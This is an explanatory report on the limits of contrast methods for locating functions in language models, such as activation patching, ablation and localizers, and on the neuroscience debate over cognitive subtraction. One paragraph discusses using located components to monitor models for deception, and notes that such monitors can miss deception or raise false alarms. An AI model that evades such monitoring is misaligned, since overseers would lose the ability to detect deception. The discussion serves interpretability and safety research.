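# Limits of locating functions in neural networks by contrasting two conditions

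## What does it mean to locate a function by contrasting two conditions?

Localization is the attempt to find which parts of a trained neural network are responsible for a given ability or behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to work out a network's algorithms from its internal numbers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) calls localization a basic goal of the field.

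A large language model contains billions of learned numbers, none of them labeled with what it does. Researchers therefore tend to look for a function by running the network in a target condition, which should need the function, and a control condition, which should not, and finding the parts whose activity or effect differs. Neuroscientists use the same approach to map the human brain. The conditions can be two sets of prompts, two versions of one prompt, or the same prompt with and without part of the network disabled.

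### How a transformer produces its output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the network as a set of parts that all add to a running total, the residual stream. At each token position, the stream is a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3 8B). It begins as the embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block and the output of an MLP block.

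An attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for that position and every earlier one. The weights sum to one. The head then adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the stream, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that fixes what the head copies. A head "attends" to a position when its weight there is large. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers after the nonlinear step are the neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. An activation is the value that any such part takes on a particular input.

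After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits. Since every part has only added to the stream, the logits are themselves a sum:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l\Big) W_U$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, $a_{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of the MLP block in layer $l$. Real models also rescale the stream just before the unembedding, so the sum is exact only if one treats the scale as a constant. A researcher can then multiply any part's output by $W_U$ to see how much that part raised or lowered the logit of a given word. In this report, "component" means any part that researchers can measure or alter separately: an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction in activation space.

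### A running example: Mary, John and the name-mover heads

Much of the evidence on localization comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in one small model, GPT-2 small. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The figure depends on the prompts. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report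 a difference of 2.57 for the same model and task.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that correspond to these steps. Duplicate Token Heads mark that "John" has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads reduce later attention to "John". Name Mover Heads, active at the last position, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three primary Name Movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the number before the point gives the layer, counted from zero). Their average attention to the correct name was 0.59. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers fed name vectors through each head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and computed the resulting logits. The input name had one of the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an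 average head.

The whole set has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues call it a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections that is responsible for some behaviour. To test whether it was responsible, they disabled every head outside the circuit and ran the task again. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference.

### Comparing average activations

In the simplest contrast, the researcher compares the network's average activations on target prompts with those on control prompts, without intervening in the network.

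One version treats each unit separately. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find language regions in the brain. They showed each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded every number in the residual stream after every layer. For Llama 3 8B that makes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. They ranked the units by Welch's t-statistic:

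$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_T - \bar{a}_C}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_C^2/n_C}}$$

The numerator is the unit's mean activation on target stimuli minus its mean on control stimuli. The denominator grows with the variance $s^2$ within each group and shrinks with the number of stimuli $n$, so a small, consistent difference can score higher than a large, inconsistent one. The highest-scoring units, such as the top 1%, become the model's "language network". This kind of procedure is called a contrast localizer. Because the percentage is fixed in advance, the procedure selects the top 1% whether or not the model contains any units that specialize in the function.

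The other version treats the activations as points in a space and looks for a direction in it. The difference-in-means direction is

$$\delta = \mu_T - \mu_C$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average activation vectors in the target and control conditions at one layer. When the prompts come in matched pairs with equal weight, this equals the average difference within pairs, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) points out. For *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the pairs consisted of the same prompt followed by two opposite answers. Researchers use the direction to read activations, by measuring how far along it a new activation lies, and also to steer the model, by adding a multiple of $\delta$ to the stream. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) applied mean differences to true and false statements, in search of a direction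 that represents truth.

Subtracting averages removes whatever has the same average in both groups and leaves everything else. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that the difference $\delta$ approximately isolates the intended direction when the other contents of the activations have similar means in the two groups. If the true statements in a sample happened to be longer than the false ones, $\delta$ would mix truth with length.

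### Activation patching

A difference in activation may have no influence on the output. Activation patching addresses this by intervening: the researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and watches the result. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, similar to the clean one but with a different right answer, and record the output.
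3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

For the running example, the clean prompt ends in "John gave a drink to" and the corrupted one in "Mary gave a drink to". If overwriting the output of head 9.9 moves the answer from "John" back towards "Mary", the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The usual score is

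$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference, always the clean prompt's answer minus the corrupted prompt's answer. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing and a score of 1 that it fully restored the clean behaviour. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this noising and the procedure above denoising. Denoising tests which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests which are necessary to maintain it, and the two can give different results. In their hypothetical example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that carries "Nobel" forward and a neuron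 that responds to the two words together. Noising detects both the head and the neuron, but denoising detects only the neuron, because restoring the head does not restore the completion while the word "Peace" is still corrupted.

How the control prompt differs from the target also affects what patching can find. The prompts below, adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda, are all controls for "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to".

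| Control prompt (shortened) | Right answer | What the contrast traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | Both the identity of the right name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | The identity of the right name, since its position is unchanged |
| Mary and John … Alice gave | None | Whether a name occurs twice at all |

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the method of corrupting a prompt affects the result. Earlier work on factual recall had added random noise to the embeddings of key words and found that important MLP blocks were concentrated in the early-middle layers. With random noise, Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak near layer 16 in GPT-2 XL. When they instead swapped in another landmark ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower"), the peak was no longer prominent; with noise it was two to five times as high. On the IOI task, patching one head at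 a time with a swapped name identified only one of the three primary Name Movers. They counted only heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, so the misses partly reflect a strict threshold, but a researcher relying on this test alone would have missed two central heads.

### Ablation

In an ablation the contrast is between the intact model and the same model with one component disabled. Its importance is the change in performance:

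$$\Delta = P(\text{ablated model}) - P(\text{intact model})$$

To remove a component, researchers must replace its value in the sum with another, and they choose among several replacements. $M(x, a)$ is the model's output on input $x$ when the component has the value $a$, and $A(x)$ is the value the component would normally take on $x$.

- Zero ablation computes $M(x, 0)$.
- Mean ablation computes $M(x, \bar{A})$, where $\bar{A}$ is the component's average over some reference set of inputs.
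- Resample ablation computes $M(x, A(x'))$, where $x'$ is another input, drawn at random. If $x'$ is instead the corrupted partner of $x$, this is the same operation as noising.

Zero has no special standing as a replacement value. Later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a rough constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which relies on zero ablation, acknowledges that the value is arbitrary and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. Mean ablation requires choosing which inputs to average over. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that some name occurs twice, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes that information and keeps the grammar.

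In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. It deletes the information the component provided about the input, and it may also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting false information or a value that conflicts with the other activations. Only the deletion bears on the component's importance. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that harms performance least, and tested it on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, this optimal constant did 11.1% of the damage done by zero ablation, 17.7% of that done by resample ablation and 33.0% of that done by mean ablation. Most of the importance measured by the standard methods on this task is thus an effect of the replacement value. The choice of ablation also changes how the components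 rank.

### Direct and total effect

When a researcher alters a component, the output can change by two routes. The component's own contribution to the logits changes, and so does the input to every later component that depends on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the corresponding quantities in the notation of causal inference, where $\text{do}(Z = z')$ means that the experimenter sets $Z$ to $z'$. For an output $Y$ on a given prompt:

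$$\text{Total effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z')) - Y$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z',\ \text{all other components held at their original values})) - Y$$

Suppose a toy model has an early head, a late head and a remainder that each add to the margin of "Mary" over "John". The early head adds 1.5. The late head depends on the early one and adds 0.4 plus 0.4 times the early head's contribution, for a total of 1.0. The remainder adds 0.5. Now suppose we set the early head's contribution to zero.

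| Run | Early head | Late head | Remainder | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Early head zeroed, late head held fixed | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Early head zeroed, late head responds | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The direct effect is 1.5 − 3.0 = −1.5, which is the loss of the early head's own contribution. The total effect is 0.9 − 3.0 = −2.1. The remaining −0.6 is the indirect effect, which passes through the late head. Under mean ablation, if the early head contributes 0.5 on average, the direct effect is −1.0 and the total effect is −1.4.

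The same model can be used to calculate a patching score. Suppose that on a control prompt the early head adds nothing, the remainder adds 0.1, and the margin is 0.5. Patching in the early head's clean value raises the late head's contribution to 1.0 and the margin to 2.6, so the score is (2.6 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.84. Ordinary patching, like ordinary ablation, measures a total effect, because later components respond to the change.

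Total effects, unlike direct effects, do not generally add up. Zeroing the late head has a total effect of −1.0, which brings the sum of the two heads' separate total effects to −3.1, but removing both at once has an effect of only −2.5. Both separate ablations include the influence that runs from one head through the other, so the sum counts it twice.

To measure a direct effect, McGrath and colleagues multiply a layer's output by the unembedding matrix while holding the final rescaling fixed. Wang and colleagues instead used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They chose the routes that run from each head to the logits without passing through other heads, and took the replacement values from the sentences about three unrelated names. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, which is how they identified these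 heads as Name Movers. Replacing the outputs of heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so in the intact model those two heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

In the toy model, the total effect is larger than the direct effect, as expected if damage spreads. McGrath and colleagues expected the same in a 7-billion-parameter model, but found that the total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts because later layers offset part of the loss (the Hydra effect).

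### The assumption under examination

These methods share the inference that a component serves the function if it differs between the conditions or if altering it changes the output. If it does not differ, or if removing it changes little, the inference is that it does not serve the function. Researchers rarely state this so plainly, but it guides how they interpret results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) give the localizer's rationale as subtracting the activity common to both conditions to leave only what is relevant to the task, though their experiments cast doubt on the method. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere in the network.

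Inferring a function from a difference between two conditions requires that the conditions differ only in that function, a requirement that psychologists call pure insertion. Finding no difference, however, does not show that a component has no function. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that handle Merkel as opposed to Biden. It misses the components that establish that the answer should be a country, which the model also needs, because they behave alike on both prompts. McGrath and colleagues likewise warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect, since other components may compensate, as backup heads can when the Name Movers are removed.

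For a task like IOI, a mistake in locating the function leaves a researcher with an incomplete diagram. A mistake matters more when the function is deception or the pursuit of a goal, because developers hope to use what they locate to monitor and correct models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) attempts this for character traits, including "evil" and sycophancy. A monitor for deception would raise false alarms if it tracked a component that the model also uses for honest answers, and it could miss deception if it left out a component that can sustain deception by itself.

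## What must be true for a difference between conditions to reveal a function?

Psychologists were isolating functions by subtraction more than a century before anyone compared activations in a language model. They developed the method to time mental processes, and brain-imaging researchers later used it to locate those processes in the brain. Many of the ideas that researchers need to judge contrasts in neural networks came from the dispute over whether subtraction works.

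### Donders's subtraction of reaction times

In the early 1860s, many scientists assumed that mental operations were instantaneous. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders and his student De Jaager set out to time them. The Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes three tasks:

- Simple: the participant sees one light and presses a button when it comes on.
- Discrimination: there are two lights and one button, and the participant presses it only for the target light.
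- Choice: there are two lights with a button each, and the participant presses the button that matches the light.

Donders reasoned that the simple task requires perception and movement, that the discrimination task also requires telling the lights apart, and that the choice task requires selecting a response as well. Subtracting one task's reaction time from the next task's should then give the duration of the added step. If the tasks took 200, 250 and 290 milliseconds, telling the lights apart would take 50 milliseconds and selecting a response would take 40. Raichle (1998) reports in *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging* that Donders put the time for discriminating a colour at about 50 milliseconds.

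The subtraction is valid only under pure insertion, the assumption that adding a process to a task neither changes the existing processes nor brings in any others. Suppose that people who have to discriminate also press the button more cautiously, which slows the movement by 20 milliseconds. The 50-millisecond difference then contains 30 milliseconds of discrimination and 20 of slower movement, which cannot be separated using the two reaction times alone.

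### From reaction times to brain areas

Positron emission tomography (PET) allowed researchers to apply the same subtraction to locations in the brain. A PET scanner can track blood flow, which rises where neurons become more active. The tracer decays by half in about two minutes, so researchers could scan one person repeatedly during different tasks. Petersen, Fox and colleagues (1988), in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*, used PET to study how people handle single words. For written words, the tasks formed a ladder:

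| Task | Control task | Intended addition |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a noun | Look at a small cross | Visual processing of words |
| Read the noun aloud | Look at a noun | Speech |
| Say a related verb ("eat" for "cake") | Read the noun aloud | Meaning and word selection |

According to *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years*, Petersen and colleagues assigned visual word forms to the left extrastriate cortex, a visual region at the back of the brain, and semantic associations to the left ventral prefrontal cortex. They inferred each region's function from the process that the task was meant to add. In *Modules and brain mapping*, Friston and Price (2011) call that inference "our first misconception".

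Raichle, who co-wrote the 1988 study, thought that imaging had resolved the problem of pure insertion. Reaction times do not reveal a change in the old processes, but a brain image shows it as a change in activity. In the word tasks, some areas that were active at one stage became inactive as the tasks became more complex. Images can expose a failure of pure insertion, as Raichle argued, but they do not always show what the failure consists of. An area that becomes more active in the harder task may be carrying out the new process or carrying out an old one more intensively, and the subtraction can give the same result in both cases.

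### When processes interact

Friston, Price and colleagues made the general case against pure insertion in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). Pure insertion requires that the components of a task do not interact. Two processes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Measuring an interaction means comparing two differences, so researchers need a factorial design, which tests every combination of the processes.

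In their own experiment, Friston, Price and colleagues studied how people recognize objects and retrieve the objects' names. Recognition activated inferotemporal regions, on the underside of the brain's temporal lobe. Name retrieval did not activate these regions by itself, but it strongly modulated their response to recognition. They concluded that inferotemporal regions take part in retrieving names when a person is naming an object.

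A made-up unit with the same pattern shows what subtraction would miss. Its activity in the four conditions is:

| | No retrieval | Retrieval | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Writing $a_{RN}$ for the activity with recognition ($R$) and name retrieval ($N$) each absent (0) or present (1), the interaction is

$$(a_{11} - a_{10}) - (a_{01} - a_{00}) = (5 - 3) - (1 - 1) = 2$$

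A researcher who compares retrieval with rest finds a difference of 0 and concludes that the unit has nothing to do with retrieval. A colleague who adds retrieval to a recognition task finds a difference of 2 and calls it a retrieval unit. Both have measured correctly, but neither description fits. The four values follow the formula

$$a = 1 + 2R + 0N + 2RN$$

so retrieval contributes only through the last term, which is zero unless recognition is also present.

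*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* recommends describing a process by its interactions and its main effect, which is its effect averaged over the other conditions. For this unit, the main effect of retrieval is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. A change of 1 occurs in neither context, so the main effect means little without the interaction.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the word-form area of the 1988 study. Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, considers a visual region that responds more to words than to strings in an invented alphabet. The region may recognize words, or it may respond to any string of letters, with other areas increasing its response when the reader silently retrieves a pronunciation. As a test, Friston suggests that if researchers could inhibit those other areas with magnetic stimulation, the region might no longer respond differently to words and non-words. In that case,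 the region would still be a necessary part of the system for reading words, but "word-form area" would be a misleading name.

*Interactive Effects of Three Core Goal Pursuit Processes on Brain Control Systems* combined keeping a goal in mind, monitoring performance and inhibiting a response. The three processes recruited a broad network but interacted in only part of it. Pure insertion can therefore fail for some regions in an experiment and be a fair approximation for others, and a simple subtraction cannot distinguish between these regions.

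### Shared processes and unintended differences

A difference in activity can mislead in three ways: an interaction may affect it, a component that both conditions need cancels out, and the conditions may differ in something besides the intended function.

| Problem | Example | Tempting conclusion | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Retrieval adds 2 during recognition and 0 otherwise | The unit performs retrieval | Retrieval strengthens a response to objects |
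| Shared component | Activity is 5 in the control and 5 in the target condition | The unit plays no part | Both conditions need the unit |
| Unintended difference | Activity is 3 at rest, 1 in the control and 2 in the target condition | The target function activates the unit | Both tasks suppress the unit, the control more |

Researchers subtract one condition from the other to remove the processes they share, because the subtraction couldn't isolate a function if those processes remained. But a small difference doesn't mean that a unit plays a small role. A unit whose activation rises from 8 to 9 scores lower than one whose activation rises from 0 to 2, even if the first contributes most to the task in both conditions.

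*Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait* describes how self-control researchers often measure response inhibition by comparing trials that require it with trials that do not. In one such task, people's efficiency at gathering evidence for a decision correlated at 0.73 between the two kinds of trial, so subtraction discards much of what distinguishes one person from another. In a separate large sample, subtraction scores were barely related across tasks and did not predict how people rated their own self-control. The efficiency measure did predict those ratings, though only weakly (a correlation of 0.18). These results concern differences between people rather than between brain regions, but in both cases subtraction removes what the two conditions share.

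Unintended differences are common when the function is broad. Creativity researchers have compared problems people solved with a sudden "Aha!" to problems they solved by analysis. *Mind the gap* objects that the two differ in several processes, including getting stuck and then restructuring the problem, so the contrast cannot isolate insight. Even simple tasks can differ in how much information a person must process or in how often an event occurs. *An information theory account of cognitive control* notes that researchers almost never measure these differences.

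The control task can also create the difference. Case Western Reserve University reports that Benjamin Kubit and Anthony Jack reexamined the right temporoparietal junction, a region many researchers had linked to redirecting attention. People suppress parts of the brain while they concentrate on certain tasks, and activity rebounds when the demand ends. Kubit and Jack argue that this release from suppression is the simplest explanation for the region's activity in attention experiments. Jack said the result puts a "big question mark" over the older theory but does not refute it. A rest condition helps to detect the problem. In the last row of the table, for example, activity in both tasks is below the resting level. Raichle describes several areas where activity falls below the resting level when people actively process what they see.

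Practice is another difference that a task's description may leave out. When people first said verbs in response to nouns, the task activated certain regions, but Raichle reports that other regions had replaced them once the task was well practised. The same subtraction could locate verb generation in different regions, depending on whether the researchers scanned people before or after practice.

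### Why redundancy appears under ablation

Redundancy causes a fourth problem, but only when researchers remove components. If two components both perform a function, both are active when the task requires it, and comparing activations finds both. If one is idle until the other fails, the comparison misses it, but the idle component contributes nothing to the intact system anyway. Ablation is more misleading. Suppose performance is 10 with either or both components and 0 with neither. Removing one component doesn't change performance, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both lowers it to 0.

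This is again an interaction, now between two removals:

$$(0 - 10) - (10 - 10) = -10$$

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when studying patients with brain damage. Friston and Price recount that researchers once hoped to find the regions that are both necessary and sufficient for a task by combining brain scans of healthy people with studies of patients. The researchers gave up that hope because different regions can often meet the same demand, a property called degeneracy. If other regions can always do the same job, no single region is necessary for the task.

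Friston and Price express the difference in probabilities. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that a patient has damage to region 1 and region 2, and assume that the two are independent. If the task needs both regions, the chance of a deficit is

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

and if either region is enough, it is $p_1 p_2$. With a 10% chance of damage to each, the first formula gives 19% and the second 1%. Patients with one damaged region reveal which formula applies only in combination with patients who have damage to both.

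Friston and Price show scans from three patients. Two had damage to only one of two pathways, one through the parietal cortex and the other through the putamen and insula, and could still read. The third had damage to both and could not read normally. This suggests that either pathway can support reading. Three patients are little evidence by themselves, but scans of healthy readers also fit this account, because people who activated the putamen more tended to activate the parietal cortex less.

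### Reading a function back from activity

A successful contrast shows that a region becomes active when people perform a function. Researchers often want to infer from activity in the region that a person is performing the function. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* warns that subtraction alone does not justify this inference. *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* argues that the inference requires a one-to-one mapping between functions and structures.

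Even when the contrast is strong, most of a region's activity can occur outside the task of interest. Suppose a region is active in 80% of trials in which people name an object and in 20% of other trials, and that naming occurs in 10% of trials. The region is then active in 8% + 18% = 26% of trials, and only 8/26, or 31%, of those involve naming. The same calculation applies to using a located component to monitor for a rare behaviour.

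### The case for functional localizers

Some researchers accept much of this criticism but still use contrasts to choose which regions to study by other means. According to EvLab's *FAQ*, every participant does two tasks in the scanner. One is a localizer, which finds the regions of interest in that person's brain. For example, comparing responses to faces and to objects identifies face-selective regions. The other task tests a hypothesis about those regions.

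*Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) defends defining functional areas separately for each person. Brains differ in shape, so the same coordinates land in different functional areas in different people. When researchers defined the fusiform face area separately for each person, it responded more selectively to faces than when they defined it from a group average, because the average mixed in neighbouring tissue.

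Their second argument concerns independent data. If a researcher searches for the spot with the largest difference and reports the difference there from the same data, noise inflates the result. The same would happen in a network. Suppose that none of a model's 131,072 units distinguishes target from control prompts. Chance alone would give the top 1% an average t-statistic of about 2.7. On new prompts, that average would fall to about zero. A localizer avoids this error if researchers select the region on one set of data and measure its response on another.

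Saxe and colleagues also argue that researchers can use a localizer without committing to a view of what the region does, since "a name is a tool, not a conclusion". Epstein and Kanwisher found an area in the parahippocampal cortex by contrasting scenes with faces and objects. They then showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture rearranged at random. The area responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, which suggested that it was responding to the layout of space rather than the number of objects. By contrast, certain frontal and parietal regions responded in so many tasks that the researchers who had located them argued against treating them as functional units.

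In their commentary on a defence of separate localizers, Friston and Henson (2006) argue that using one assumes a region's selectivity is the same in every context. People might view faces passively in one session and hold them in memory in another. If the memory task changes the response to faces, researchers cannot separate the region's general preference for faces from the part of its response that depends on the task. Friston and Henson would instead make the comparison of faces with objects one factor in a factorial design for the main experiment. They also note that studying one region cannot show that the response is specific to it. Faces activate occipital and superior temporal areas too, but the fusiform face area gets most of the attention.

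The two groups also disagree about bias, and each is right about a different quantity. A researcher who selects a region by its preference for faces cannot use the same data to estimate the size of that preference, as Saxe and colleagues argue. But those data can still test the effect of the memory task, or its interaction with faces, as Friston and Henson argue, because in a balanced design those quantities are statistically independent of the one used for selection. Saxe and colleagues agree that researchers should combine localizers with factorial designs and whole-brain analyses, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to collect the localizer data separately. Friston and Henson expected localizers to disappear, but researchers have since extended them to language models.

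### Factorial and conjunction designs

Factorial designs test for interactions directly but need many conditions. If each of $k$ processes can be present or absent, there are $2^k$ conditions, or 32 for five processes. Saxe and colleagues object that many of these conditions may be of no interest and leave less scanning time for the important ones. Friston and Henson answer that the additional data make the estimate of noise more precise. A harder limitation is that a factorial design covers only the factors the experimenter has thought of. If the target condition is also longer or less familiar, and the experimenter does not vary length or familiarity, the design cannot separate their effects from the function's.

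A conjunction design uses several contrasts that have the intended function in common and little else. Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, use conjunctions to find the activity that tasks share and interactions to find what is specific to one task. Suppose that researchers study naming with one contrast based on pictures and another based on colours:

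| | Pictures: difference | Colours: difference | Average | Present in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Unit B | 4 | 0 | 2 | No |

Averaging the contrasts ranks the units equally, but their conjunction selects only unit A. Friston and Price add the condition that the effect should not interact with the type of contrast, which unit A also meets. A conjunction excludes the effects of a confound that occurs in only one of the contrasts, but not those of a confound common to both. If naming is harder than its control task for both pictures and colours, the conjunction will also select units that respond to difficulty. A conjunction also misses components that perform the function in only one context.

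Researchers still use subtraction. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* presents it as a useful starting point and advises comparing the target with a variety of controls.

### What carries over to neural networks

Trained networks avoid several difficulties of brain imaging. A researcher can read every activation exactly, instead of inferring activity from blood flow in a patch of tissue that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A unit has the same position in every run of the same model, so researchers don't need a localizer to find it again, though they still have to find corresponding units when they compare separately trained models. Practice on earlier prompts also doesn't affect later ones, as long as the model's weights stay fixed and each prompt starts afresh.

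Networks still have interactions because they are nonlinear by design, so pure insertion can fail even in a single neuron. For example, a neuron might output $\max(0,\ r + n - 1)$, where $r$ and $n$ are each 1 when their feature is present in the input and 0 otherwise. Adding the second feature raises the output from 0 to 1 if the first is present, and leaves it at 0 otherwise.

The choice of output measure can also create an interaction. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and each of two components adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the correct word.

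| Components present | Logit difference | Probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| One | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | 4 | 0.98 |

Each component adds 2 to the logit whether or not the other is present, so the two do not interact on that scale. But the first component added raises the probability by 0.38, and the second raises it by only 0.10. A researcher who looked only at probabilities could mistake two independent contributions for partial redundancy.

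Ablation makes some of the neuroscientists' thought experiments routine in neural networks. Friston's test of the word-form area required inhibiting one region while recording from another, which takes a few lines of code in a network. To study redundancy, neuroscientists must wait for patients with the right combination of injuries, whereas a researcher can disable any set of a network's components. But there are too many possible subsets to test them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

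Finding a suitable control condition is difficult even with full access to the activations. Researchers can make two prompts identical except for one word, whereas brain-imaging researchers can rarely match two mental states so closely. But changing one word can alter several computations, as it does in the Mary and John prompts. Honest and deceptive prompts are even harder to match because they may also differ in topic, tone or instructions.

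## Do the locations a contrast selects pass tests by removal and by editing?

A contrast shows which units respond differently to two sets of prompts, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that difference. Researchers test this by removing the selected units to see whether the ability suffers, or by editing the model at the selected location to see whether its behaviour changes as intended. Units selected for language passed the removal test easily. The results for arithmetic and reasoning about beliefs are much weaker, and successful edits have proved poor evidence that a function is located where the edit was made.

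### Removing language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues brought the localizer from brain imaging to language models. They used it to select language units in 18 models, and in ten of these they set the selected units to zero. For comparison, they removed equally many units drawn at random from the rest of the model, repeating the draw three times. They tested the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which measure knowledge of grammar, and on GLUE, a broader set of language tasks. Averaging their scores over the ten models and three benchmarks gives:

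| Share of units removed | Score without language units | Score without random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

With the selected 1% of units removed, several models scored close to 50% on BLiMP, the score expected from guessing. Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead.

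The selected units also responded as expected to new material. They were more active for sentences than for scrambled words or non-words, and more active for natural language than for equations or C++ code.

The removal test shows that the models need these units, but not that the units serve only language. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that language models show no such separation in their experiment, because a model without its language units cannot understand a question and so fails any task put to it in words. The contrast is also very broad, since sentences differ from strings of non-words in grammar, meaning and familiarity. It could therefore select units involved in almost anything a model does with ordinary text.

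### Removing reasoning units

In the same study, AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two localizers for more specific abilities. The first, for theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe or want), compared ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten about a photograph, map or sign that had become out of date. Both kinds of story involve outdated information, but only the false-belief stories require reasoning about what someone thinks. The second localizer compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. In the brain, that contrast finds the multiple demand network, a set of regions that become more active as many kinds of task get harder.

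Removing the top 1% of arithmetic units from ten models lowered their average accuracy on MATH, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, from 37.5% to 34.3%. Removing random units lowered it to 35.7%. Guessing would give 25%, and two of the models scored within about three points of that before any units were removed, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The theory-of-mind test was ToMi, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object while another character is either present or absent. When the character is absent, the right answer is where that character wrongly believes the object to be. Average accuracy on these false-belief questions fell from 61.7% to 50.9% without the theory-of-mind units, and to 53.8% without random units.

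In Phi-3.5-Mini, removing the theory-of-mind units and removing random units both lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 51% to 18%. Without the random control, the drop would have looked like a severe loss of theory of mind. Both removals also raised accuracy on true-belief questions, from 86% to 97% or more. A damaged model that tended to name the object's current location would produce this pattern, because that answer is right when the character saw the move and wrong when the character missed it.

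AlKhamissi and colleagues reported finding specialized units for these abilities in only some of the models. They noted that they used one benchmark for each ability and no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

### A larger test with two controls

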